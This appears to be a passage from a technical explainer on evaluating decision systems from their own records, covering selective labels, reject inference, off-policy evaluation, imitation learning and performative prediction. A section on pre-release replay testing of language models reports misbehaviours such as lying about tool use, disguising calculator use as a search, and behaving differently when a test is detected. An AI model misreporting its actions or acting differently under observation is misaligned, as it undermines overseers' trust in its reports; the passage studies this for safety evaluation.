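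The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. Critics also objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime, and that drug use does not always happen at home, where the survey estimates place it. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drug crime because surveys measure it independently of the police. Lum added that the feedback result does not require the survey estimates to be accurate.

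Ensign and colleagues took their starting counts from the same Oakland records and their crime rates from the survey estimates, then ran PredPol 300 times, each for a simulated year. The split of patrols between the two busiest districts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct 56.7%. With the filter, the split still fluctuated, but around the correct value.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), some of whom developed the algorithm, examines real patrols in three Los Angeles police divisions. Officers received a daily map of 20 target areas, and random assignment determined whether the algorithm or a human analyst chose that day's areas. Arrests in the target areas were roughly twice as high on the algorithm's days as on the analyst's (208 versus 102 in one division), but the algorithm's areas also had more reported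 crime. The racial mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly.

The trial provides little evidence about runaway feedback, because the algorithm used burglaries and car thefts, which victims mostly report themselves. If it had learned from arrests, choosing an area would have doubled the data from that area. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests as input.

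### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to accept some cases at random. Suppose a lender would normally refuse 1,000 applicants but approves 50 of them by lottery, so each represents 20 applicants. If 15 of the 50 default, the estimated default rate for all 1,000 is 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The estimate assumes little beyond a fair lottery that staff do not override.

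Collecting such data leads to extra defaults, which may be why the data are rare. Kozodoi and colleagues knew of only one earlier series of papers that had them. In bail, the harm would include crimes against other people, so a court could hardly release its highest-risk defendants at random.

Sometimes a randomised comparison group already exists. In New York City, which judge hears a bail case depends largely on who is working that day, and some judges release more people than others. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this variation to test an algorithm on the city's records. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and asked which of them a stricter judge should have jailed. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this approach contraction.

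The stricter judges jailed an extra 13 percentage points of defendants and reduced failures to appear in court by 18.7%. Jailing the same number in order of predicted risk would have reduced them by 32.9%.

This comparison doesn't need outcomes for jailed defendants, but it assumes that all the judges see similar cases. It can test only rules stricter than the most lenient judge, and it requires judges who disagree. Where experts always agree, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) fills in the missing labels by assuming that their agreement means they are right.

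An automated system that applies one cut-off to everyone removes the disagreement that made the bail study possible. Its operator can recreate some of that disagreement by randomly assigning cases to different rules, just as the Los Angeles police randomly assigned days, but some cases will then get a rule the operator considers worse.

Other outcomes can be observed whatever the system decides. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) tracks cryptocurrency tokens that a trading program declined to buy, which is possible because their prices remain public. These prices may differ from what the program would have got, because its purchase could have moved the market. Similarly, a hospital can find out what happened to patients who went elsewhere by linking its records to other hospitals' records. This method relies on the outside source recording outcomes equally well for accepted and rejected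 cases.

Collecting outside records costs money, so the choice of records matters. To compare ways of choosing, Mansouri hid known loan outcomes and then recovered about 16% of them. Choosing the outcomes that most affected the range of possible tail risks removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% for choosing at random.

The remaining option is to model the missing outcomes. Lenders call this reject inference. They train a model on accepted applicants, use it to predict how refused applicants would have behaved, and add the predictions to the training data. This causes no extra defaults, but in its simplest form it assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as accepted ones with the same recorded details. That assumption fails if staff refused people because of something missing from the data, such as a court judgment for debt. Kleinberg and colleagues made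 a similar assumption when they estimated that the algorithm could jail 41.8% fewer people without increasing crime. Their results were qualitatively similar under fairly extreme departures from that assumption.

*Reject Inference* (2025) reports that some credit researchers attribute any benefit from reject inference to chance, while others expect moderate gains. Kozodoi and colleagues found modest gains from using it in training and larger gains from correcting the evaluation. Using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

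*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and saw 169 defaults, and concludes that the data do not identify what reject inference is supposed to correct. *SR-Fraud* (2026) reports a more favourable result from replaying past payments through a fraud detector. Using inferred outcomes for blocked payments raised recall, the share of fraud caught, by 12.3 percentage points, compared with 15.0 using the true outcomes.

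An analyst can also give a range instead of a single guess. Mansouri's method sets a limit on how much the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases. Suppose half of the accepted applicants with the same recorded details default. If the odds can differ by at most a factor of 2, the default rate among similar refused applicants is between one third and two thirds. The analyst must use outside knowledge to choose the limit, because it can't be calculated from the records.

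Wider ranges make fewer comparisons decisive. In the test with hidden loan outcomes, the true limit on the difference between observed and hidden cases was 3. Assuming no difference ranked all 120 pairs of models, but 16 of them wrongly. Assuming a limit of 3 correctly ranked 37 of the 60 pairs at the stricter tail level and left the other 23 undecided.

### Repeated retraining on accepted applicants

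The assumptions behind these models matter more when a lender retrains repeatedly, because each model's approvals determine which outcomes the next one learns from. *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that reject inference in a retraining cycle can raise accuracy while recall collapses.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how badly retraining on accepted applicants can go wrong. In their example, every applicant would repay a loan. One tenth of applicants are type 1 and the rest are type 2. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from zero to some maximum. It scores type 1 applicants θ and type 2 applicants −θ, and the lender accepts anyone with a score of at least zero.

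With complete data, the best θ is zero, and the lender accepts everyone. But if the lender starts with any θ above zero, it accepts only type 1 applicants, who all repay. Retraining on those records pushes θ to its maximum. The lender then confidently refuses 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid, while its records show no defaults. The model is deliberately too simple, so this is a worst case. The failure does not depend on people reacting to the model, a separate effect that the paper also studies.

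Valdrighi and colleagues propose using the real outcomes of accepted applicants and a near-worst-case estimate for refused ones. The worst case comes from a range of possible repayment rates, initially 0% to 100%. The range narrows if similar applicants have similar repayment rates. For example, suppose people with one profile repay 70% of the time, and the rate can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of difference between profiles. Applicants one unit away must then repay between 55% and 85% of the time.

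A simulated lending market tested the method with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining, using real credit-score data only to set the starting conditions. The average width of the range fell to about 8 percentage points. The method stayed closer than any alternative to the model a lender would reach with outcomes for every applicant. Adding data from earlier rounds to ordinary retraining made almost no difference, probably because that data lacked similar applicants too.

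The main experiments assume that the lender knows the limit on how quickly repayment rates can change between profiles. Setting this limit 50% too high or too low barely affected the model's loss, but a limit that is too low can invalidate the guarantee. A lender with a fixed cut-off cannot learn the limit from accepted applicants alone, so in a further experiment Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

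## Judging a new policy from an old policy's records

Before a company releases a new version of a decision system, it wants to know how that version will perform. But the company's records are of decisions the old version made, and the new version would have made some of them differently. Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's performance from records that a different policy produced.

For single decisions, a company can use inverse-probability weighting to judge a new policy from an old policy's records, if it saved the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions. But many systems make a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation the system faces next. A chatbot's reply influences the user's next message, and a steering command determines what the camera sees a moment later. The new policy would therefore act differently in the recorded situations and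 also encounter different situations.

### Weighting whole sequences

A website studied by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, chooses between two classes of advertisement 20 times for each visitor, and its reward is the number of clicks. To estimate how a new policy would do, the tester multiplies the total reward of each recorded sequence by the weight

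w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a₂₀|s₂₀) / π_old(a₂₀|s₂₀)]

and averages the results. Here s is the situation at each step, a is the action the old policy took, and π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes that action in that situation. This method is called importance sampling.

The method works because the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of the policy's actions and the visitor's responses. In a given situation, the probability of each response to an advertisement is the same whichever policy chose it, so the response probabilities cancel when the tester divides the sequence's probability under one policy by its probability under the other. The tester therefore needs the old policy's action probabilities but no model of the visitors.

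Because the weight is multiplied at every step, the estimate can be far off when records are long. Suppose the old policy chose between the two classes by tossing a fair coin, while the new one makes a definite choice every time. Each recorded action that agrees with the new policy doubles the weight, and any action that disagrees sets it to zero. A 20-step record therefore has a weight of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 if all the actions agree, which happens in one record out of 1,048,576. The estimate is correct on average, but a tester with 100,000 records has a 91% chance of finding no match and estimating the reward as zero. If one record matches, the estimate is more than ten times that record's reward.

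Policies that differ less have the same problem over longer sequences. The table gives a rule-of-thumb estimate of how many records from the new policy would be as informative as 100,000 records from the coin-tossing policy.

| New policy's chance of choosing its preferred class | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82,000 | 46,000 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 8,400 | 5 | Less than 1 |
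| 100% | 3,100 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

Rare, very large weights also make it hard to tell how uncertain an estimate is. Thomas and colleagues tested this on a standard control problem in which a weak car must climb a hill, using 100,000 records of 20 steps each and rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average weighted reward was 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. A standard formula that allows for the largest possible value gave a 95% lower bound of about −5.8 million, which is uninformative because the quantity being estimated cannot be negative.

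Thomas and colleagues cap each weighted reward at a threshold. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one, and this bound no longer depends on the largest possible weight. The threshold must be low enough to limit extreme values without discarding too much real reward, so they choose it using a twentieth of the records and calculate the bound from the rest. In the car problem this gave a lower bound of 0.154.

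Other methods try to avoid the long product of ratios. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) compares how often each policy visits each situation, then weights single steps instead of whole sequences. In its example, the situations form a ring, and the old policy mostly moves clockwise while the new one mostly moves anticlockwise. The product of ratios varies enormously, but over the long run both policies spend the same share of time at each point on the ring, so one ratio per step is enough. In most real problems, though, the tester has to estimate how often the new policy would visit each situation, and that estimate can be wrong.

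A simpler method weights each reward only by the actions taken up to that point, since later actions cannot have affected it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that neither method is guaranteed to reduce the random variation when sequences have a fixed length. Doubly robust estimators instead predict the reward with a model and use the weights only to correct the model's errors, which usually helps if the predictions are good.

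### Actions the old policy never took

All of these methods need coverage, meaning records of every action the new policy would take, in the situations where it would take it. Suppose a hospital's dosing system has never given more than 10 mg of a drug, and a new version would give 15 mg to 5% of patients. The higher dose might cure those patients or poison them, and the old system's records would be identical in both cases. Any method that uses only those records must therefore give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in at least one. As with a lender's refused applicants, more records of the same kind would not help.

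A pharmacologist might argue from the effects of 8 mg and 10 mg that 15 mg is safe. That may be a good argument, but it relies on knowledge of the drug rather than on the records.

Importance sampling doesn't reveal such gaps to the tester. Thomas and colleagues point out that the formula never divides by zero, because an action with zero probability under the old policy never appears in its records. As with cases that an active learner could never select, the missing sequences contribute nothing, so the estimate is too low on average. If rewards are never negative, a lower bound on performance remains valid, but if the tester is estimating harm, the new policy looks safer than it is.

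The average weight is a partial check on coverage. It should be close to 1 if coverage is full, and in the dosing example it would be about 0.95. But in the coin-tossing example the average is usually zero despite full coverage, because matching records are so rare. A low average can therefore mean either that some actions are missing or that there are too few records.

Small gaps in coverage add up over a sequence. If 1% of the new policy's actions at each step lack coverage, about 18% of its 20-step sequences contain at least one such action. Developers who want to use a policy's records to evaluate later versions therefore have to make that policy vary its actions during deployment, as far as safety allows.

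### Copying an expert's decisions

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded decisions by an expert, such as a human driver. Counting how often the policy's choice differs from the expert's on records held back from training tests the policy only in situations that the expert got into. When the policy drives, its own mistakes take it into situations that the records don't contain.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how quickly mistakes can build up. Let ε be the policy's error rate on the expert's records and T the number of steps. At each step, the policy has a chance ε of making a mistake that takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where it may be wrong for up to T further steps. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be as high as T × ε × T = T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1% and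 100 steps, one would predict 0.1 mistakes per drive from the held-back records, but this bound allows 10. Some problems do show this quadratic growth, so a better proof cannot remove it.

Their remedy is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's records.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
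4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

Active data acquisition is useful here because the expert labels situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A policy trained to copy a human player did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely included a recovery from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never did after 15.

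In a platform game, a policy trained to copy an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its records did not show how to get free of one. DAgger collected examples of being stuck and learned from them. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. There, the policy's earlier outputs affected only a small part of its next inputs, so its mistakes did not take it far from the training data.

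DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the learned policies get into. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A driver who drifts out of lane can usually steer back, so u is small and the cost grows linearly with T. If a mistake can't be undone, u may be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again. The guarantee also assumes that:

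- some available policy can match the expert well across all the situations collected,
- the training method does nearly as well over the rounds as the best single policy would have done, and
- there are enough rounds, roughly in proportion to uT.

Even then, it guarantees only that at least one of the policies produced is good, so the developers still have to find out which one. They also have to collect the data by letting imperfect policies act. That is harmless in a racing game, but on a public road an expert would have to be ready to take control.

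*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) narrowed the theoretical gap between copying records and consulting the expert. It analyses training with log loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. The paper proves that the number of recorded demonstrations needed can grow linearly with task length, provided that the expert always chooses the same action in a given situation and the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses one set of parameters at every step. Without further assumptions, consulting the expert during training cannot improve on this guarantee. If the expert sometimes chooses at random, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general.

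In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copied policy did not fall further behind the expert as tasks got longer. They still think that consulting the expert probably helps in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture. Their result is about how much data training requires. It is less helpful to a tester who knows only the error rate on the expert's records, because the policy's gap to the expert could still grow quadratically with task length at that same error rate.

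### Learning from another agent's experience

Recorded rewards do not solve this problem either. In tandem experiments by Ostrovski and colleagues, the passive copy of a game-playing program played badly even when it started with the active copy's weights.

In one variant, the passive copy only had to learn to predict the scores that would follow each move in the active copy's games. Its predictions were accurate for moves that were common in the data but poor for rare ones, some of which it rated too highly. When it chose moves using these predictions, its play collapsed. This is especially worrying for anyone who relies on held-back records, because a test on more of the active copy's games would have shown a small average error, since rare moves would have been rare there too.

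More training on the same data made the passive copy worse, and a larger store of the active copy's past games mostly delayed the decline. Training the passive copy partly on its own play helped much more. When its own play made up 10% to 20% of the training data, the gap between the two copies shrank substantially, and when it made up half, the gap disappeared.

Methods for learning entirely from records now usually include some protection against this failure. Ostrovski and colleagues list several kinds in use by 2021. Some methods keep the new policy close to the recorded actions, while others assume low rewards for actions with little data. Developers can also collect larger and more varied datasets, or train a model of the environment to fill the gaps. Most of the mathematical guarantees at that time covered only tables or linear models, not deep networks.

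These protections make a policy trained on records less likely to fail in use, mainly by keeping it away from actions the records do not cover. They also prevent it from finding improvements among those actions, and they give a tester no information about what those actions would have led to.

### Releasing only if a lower bound beats the current policy

Since estimates from old records can be badly wrong, a developer can require strong evidence before replacing a policy that already works. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an update gate, a test that a new version must pass before release. The method uses a fifth of the records to find one promising candidate, then the rest to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound is at least as high as a baseline, such as the current policy's estimated performance,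 the candidate passes. Otherwise the method returns "no solution found" and the old policy stays.

Testing only one candidate on the second set avoids trying many flawed versions until one passes by luck. When records are scarce, the method also limits how far the candidate can move from the old policy. For example, if the old policy takes an action 40% of the time and the candidate may move at most halfway toward never or always taking it, the candidate will take that action between 20% and 70% of the time.

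The number of records needed depends on the difference between the policies and on the type of bound. In the earlier website study, which used a simulator trained on real visitor data, the old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per 20-step sequence and the new one about 0.086, a 12% improvement. It still took 2 million records to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better at all. The lower bound on its clicks per sequence was then 0.077, perhaps too small a gain to justify switching, and another 3 million records raised the bound to 0.0803.

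On the hill-climbing car, the capped bound needed about 900 records to approve any improvement, or 400 with the limit on how far the candidate could move. A bootstrap bound, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the records, needed as few as 50 in some tests, but it relies on an approximation, so its true error rate can exceed the stated one. In practice, Thomas and colleagues found few errors with any of their bounds. Fewer than 0.6% of the approved policies in the car problem were worse than the baseline, and none were in the other two problems.

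The guarantee assumes that new visitors will behave as past ones did, although it allows for visitors reacting to each advertisement in a sequence. If the new policy changes who comes to the site, or if people's tastes shift, the stated confidence is only approximate. The guarantee also covers only the quantity that the developer chose to measure. Average clicks can rise while a rare harm becomes more common, so the harm needs its own bound.

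Repeated updates weaken the guarantee further. Each update has a chance δ of approving a policy that is worse than the baseline. The original paper stated that the chance of at least one such approval was at most 2δ over any number of updates. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ for k updates. If δ is 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates, which is no guarantee. To keep the overall risk within 5% over 20 updates, each update would need an error rate of 0.25%, and therefore more records.

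### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Weighting whole sequences does not work for most changes to a language model. A reply may contain hundreds of word fragments, each chosen from tens of thousands of options, so the new model would almost never write the same reply as the old one. A developer can instead have the new model reply to an old conversation and judge that reply directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents this method as Deployment Simulation.

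To forecast how often a new model will misbehave, OpenAI takes a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, after automatically removing identifying information. The new model replies to each message, with the earlier conversation left unchanged. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, while another model counts known kinds, such as lying about using a tool. The forecast is the share of replies that contain misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI checks the forecast by applying the same measurements to real conversations.

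This avoids the coverage problem for actions, because the new model takes the actions itself. Coverage of situations still matters, since the new model is tested only in conversations that people had with an older one.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report the full results for 20 kinds of misbehaviour across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The team made its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but revised them after the release because it had improved its method. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

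The usual baseline is a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the six cases the difficult prompts got wrong involved extremist content. None of the models had failed on the extremist content prompts, so the scores stayed the same even though the real rates changed.

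The forecasts of actual rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so that a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies might come out as 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger:

| Behaviour of GPT-5.4 | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Actual per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast of its rate was too low by a factor of 21. Replay had done better at discovering the behaviour, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it before that model's release.

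For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation gave a more accurate forecast than an assumption of no change from the previous model for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. When rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in eight of 11 cases. These cases matter most for a release decision, but developers cannot know beforehand which they are.

Replay is clearly more realistic than traditional evaluations. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or tests, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly 100% of traditional evaluations as tests. A model that behaves better when it detects a test is therefore less likely to distort replay results.

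OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because a command can change files or send a message. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses in 120,000 internal coding sessions. With access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past tool responses, this model simulated them well enough that a model used to pick out the real session did little better than chance.

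### Where the new model would have led the user

Each simulation ends after one reply, so the user never responds to the new model. Suppose a lonely user asks a chatbot for company. The old model suggests calling a friend, and the conversation soon ends. The new model is warmer. It would keep the user talking for another 40 messages and make its serious mistakes near the end. Replay can test the new model's reply to the user's opening message, but the records don't contain the later messages the user would have sent it.

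The forecast can then be wrong even if the simulation reproduces every reply perfectly. Suppose the new model misbehaves in 0.1% of replies in ordinary conversations and 2% of replies in these long, dependent ones. If the dependent conversations make up 0.1% of the old traffic, the forecast is 102 cases per 100,000 replies. If the new model's manner raises their share to 5%, the actual rate is 195 per 100,000. Imitation learning has the same weakness, because the test covers situations that another policy led to.

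The threefold underestimate for emotional reliance fits this explanation but does not confirm it. Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors remained, which suggests that they came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as unrealistic tools. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. GPT-5.4's own conversations include users' responses to its earlier replies, so this comparison captures some of what replaying an older model's conversations misses, but it can be made only after release.

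In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That is mildly reassuring for similar successive models, but a simulated user may not respond to a very different model as real people would. The check on GPT-5.4 also covered only days 7 to 21 after release. If users came to rely on the model more over several months, neither the forecast nor the check would have shown it.

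## How predictions change the outcomes a model is retrained on

A prediction about people often affects what happens to them. A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation app that sends thousands of drivers down an empty side road will cause a traffic jam there. The outcomes in these cases are recorded, unlike those of applicants a lender refuses, but the model helped to produce them.

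Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this effect its name and worked out when repeated retraining copes with it.

### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that follows its release. Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed distribution. In performative prediction, each θ has its own, and the rule that links them is the distribution map. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the cases that follow its own release:

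PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first model's deployment produces. Retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own deployment produces.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss has a label X of +1 or −1. The model forecasts a chance of heads of 0.5 + θX, but the forecast affects the true chance, which is 0.5 + μX + εθX. We set μ and ε to 0.2 and consider only tosses labelled +1, since the others are a mirror image.

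Before any model is released, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so ordinary learning gives θ = 0.2. Releasing that model raises the chance of heads to 74%, and retraining gives θ = 0.24. The next round gives 0.248, and repeated retraining settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

| θ | Forecast chance of heads | True chance after release | Average squared error |
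|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (ordinary learning) | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model exaggerates the coin's bias, but its bolder forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Retraining cannot find this model because each round treats the latest data as fixed and corrects the exaggeration, which makes the coin less lopsided and harder to predict. A model can therefore stop changing under retraining without being optimal.

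"Best" here means only the lowest prediction error. A recommender that makes its users more predictable may be closer to its performative optimum even if those users are worse off.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), points out that a tester can confirm a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produces. To confirm that the model is optimal, the tester would have to know how every other possible model would perform on the data that model would produce.

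### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. The three terms are:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data distribution moves when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between distributions is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, as if they were piles of earth.
- β, the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. If β is large, a small change in the data can pull the best model a long way.
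- γ, the strong convexity, is the minimum curvature of the loss around its lowest point. If γ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side, which holds the best model in place.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example, the distance falls to a fifth each time, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. If εβ/γ is 0.9, ten retrainings might still leave 35% of the original distance.

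The conditions are hard to relax. If the loss is linear in θ, with no curvature, retraining can alternate forever between the two ends of the allowed range, however weakly the predictions affect the data. The theorem also assumes that each round trains on the whole distribution. For finite samples, the original guarantee holds only if the ratio is below one half, and the number of cases required grows exponentially with the number of variables per case.

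Neural networks don't meet the curvature condition, because their loss is not convex in their weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by working with the network's predictions instead of its weights, since common losses curve upwards in the predictions. But this requires a stricter limit on how the data respond to a new model. In particular, the model may change how common each kind of case is, but it may not create new kinds or eliminate existing ones. That seems a strong assumption when people are trying to game the system.

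### Retraining towards the worst model

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other, but that distance can be so large that the result guarantees nothing. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges to the only stable model, which has the highest performative risk of any model.

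In their example every case has the same value, z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. Take β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and add 1 to the loss to keep it positive. The ratio εβ/γ is 0.75, so retraining converges. Starting from θ = 1, each round multiplies θ by 0.75:

| Version | θ | Loss on the previous version's data | Loss after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | n/a | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.719 | 0.859 |
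| 3 | 0.5625 | 0.842 | 0.921 |
| 4 | 0.4219 | 0.911 | 0.956 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Version 2 has a loss of 0.719 on data where version 1 has a loss of 0.750, so it looks like an improvement, but after release its loss is 0.859. The same happens in every later round. An update gate that compares each candidate with the current version on the newest records would approve every candidate, and the system would get steadily worse until it reached the worst model available. More test data from the current version would not help, because the comparison is accurate for the data it uses.

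This example is constructed and should not be taken as typical, but it shows that convergence does not guarantee good performance. Miller and colleagues show that, under a further condition on how the data respond, the problem cannot arise if ε is below γ/(2β), half the limit for convergence. The performative risk then has a single lowest point that a developer can search for.

One proposed method first estimates how the data respond to different models, then picks the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. To make that estimate, a developer has to release different models. This is deliberate active data acquisition, and it has the same kind of drawback as a lender's lottery.

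### Cut-offs that make the data jump

The convergence theorem requires the data to change gradually as the model changes, and decisions with a cut-off break this requirement. For example, many US schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin that students' actual chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off.

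Suppose, as an extreme case, that students graduate if they get help and not otherwise, and that the school helps everyone whose forecast chance of graduating is below 50%. If the model forecasts 0% for every student, they all get help and graduate. Retrained on that year's results, it forecasts 100%, so nobody gets help and nobody graduates. The next version forecasts 0% again. Perdomo and colleagues use the same alternating sequence, without the school, to show that a stable model may not exist.

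If the school retrains on all past years instead of only the latest one, the forecasts run 0%, 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43% and approach 50%. Farina and Perdomo prove a general result of this kind for any online algorithm whose average regret shrinks towards zero, meaning that over time it does about as well as the best fixed model in hindsight. Choosing at random among the versions the algorithm has produced gives a mixture that is approximately stable, however the population responds to predictions. For squared error, the remaining instability is roughly inversely proportional to the number of versions.

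Allowing a mixture makes a stable solution much easier to find. When predictions strongly affect the data, finding a single stable model belongs to a class of problems with no known fast algorithm. But a tester vouching for a mixture has to consider every version in it, since any user may get any of them.

Farina and Perdomo argue that common learning algorithms therefore tend to prevent runaway feedback. That is true in the sense that there is eventually no reason to change the models, but it is weak evidence about how the people concerned fare. In the school example, the stable mixture leaves about half of the students without a diploma. Every student would graduate if the model always forecast a 0% chance of graduating, even though every forecast would be wrong.

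Outside events can make retraining more or less reliable. In the mixture model of *Partially Performative Prediction*, a share α of the data comes from sources that the system does not affect. If that share is constant, the convergence condition relaxes to (1 − α)εβ/γ < 1. When half of the data comes from outside, predictions can influence the other half twice as strongly before convergence is no longer guaranteed. However, the stable model changes whenever the outside data change, and the total extra loss from retraining grows with how far the stable model moves. Retraining on recent data therefore works well when the world changes slowly, but badly when it changes unpredictably.

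### Warnings that look false because they worked

Hospitals use predictions to change outcomes, so the better a warning system works, the more it affects the outcomes in its own records. Suppose that 40 out of 100 patients with a certain pattern of test results would die without early treatment. A model warns about all 100, doctors treat them, and only 10 die. The other 90 warnings look like false alarms, although 30 of those patients would have died without the treatment.

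A model retrained on these records learns that the pattern carries a 10% risk. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 20%, they stop treating patients with this pattern, and the death rate returns to 40 in 100.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this process using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how well the treatment worked and how often doctors followed the model. To compare versions of the model fairly, they set each one to flag 90% of the patients who had the outcome, then measured specificity, the share of the other patients it did not flag.

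- A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of specificity after a single retraining.
- A death model built after the hospital had started using a model for acute kidney injury lost 8% to 15%.
- When both models were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The second result shows why developers may be wrong to think their data are passive. The kidney model's decisions had altered the death model's training data, even though the death model's own decisions had not. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* gives the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A system that prevents sepsis also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, which changes the data for any later model of mortality.

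These figures come from a simulation using simple yes-or-no classifiers, and a hospital rarely knows in advance how well the treatment will work or how often staff will act on a warning. Still, Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that maintained performance in every setting. They recommend recording which patients' care a model influenced.

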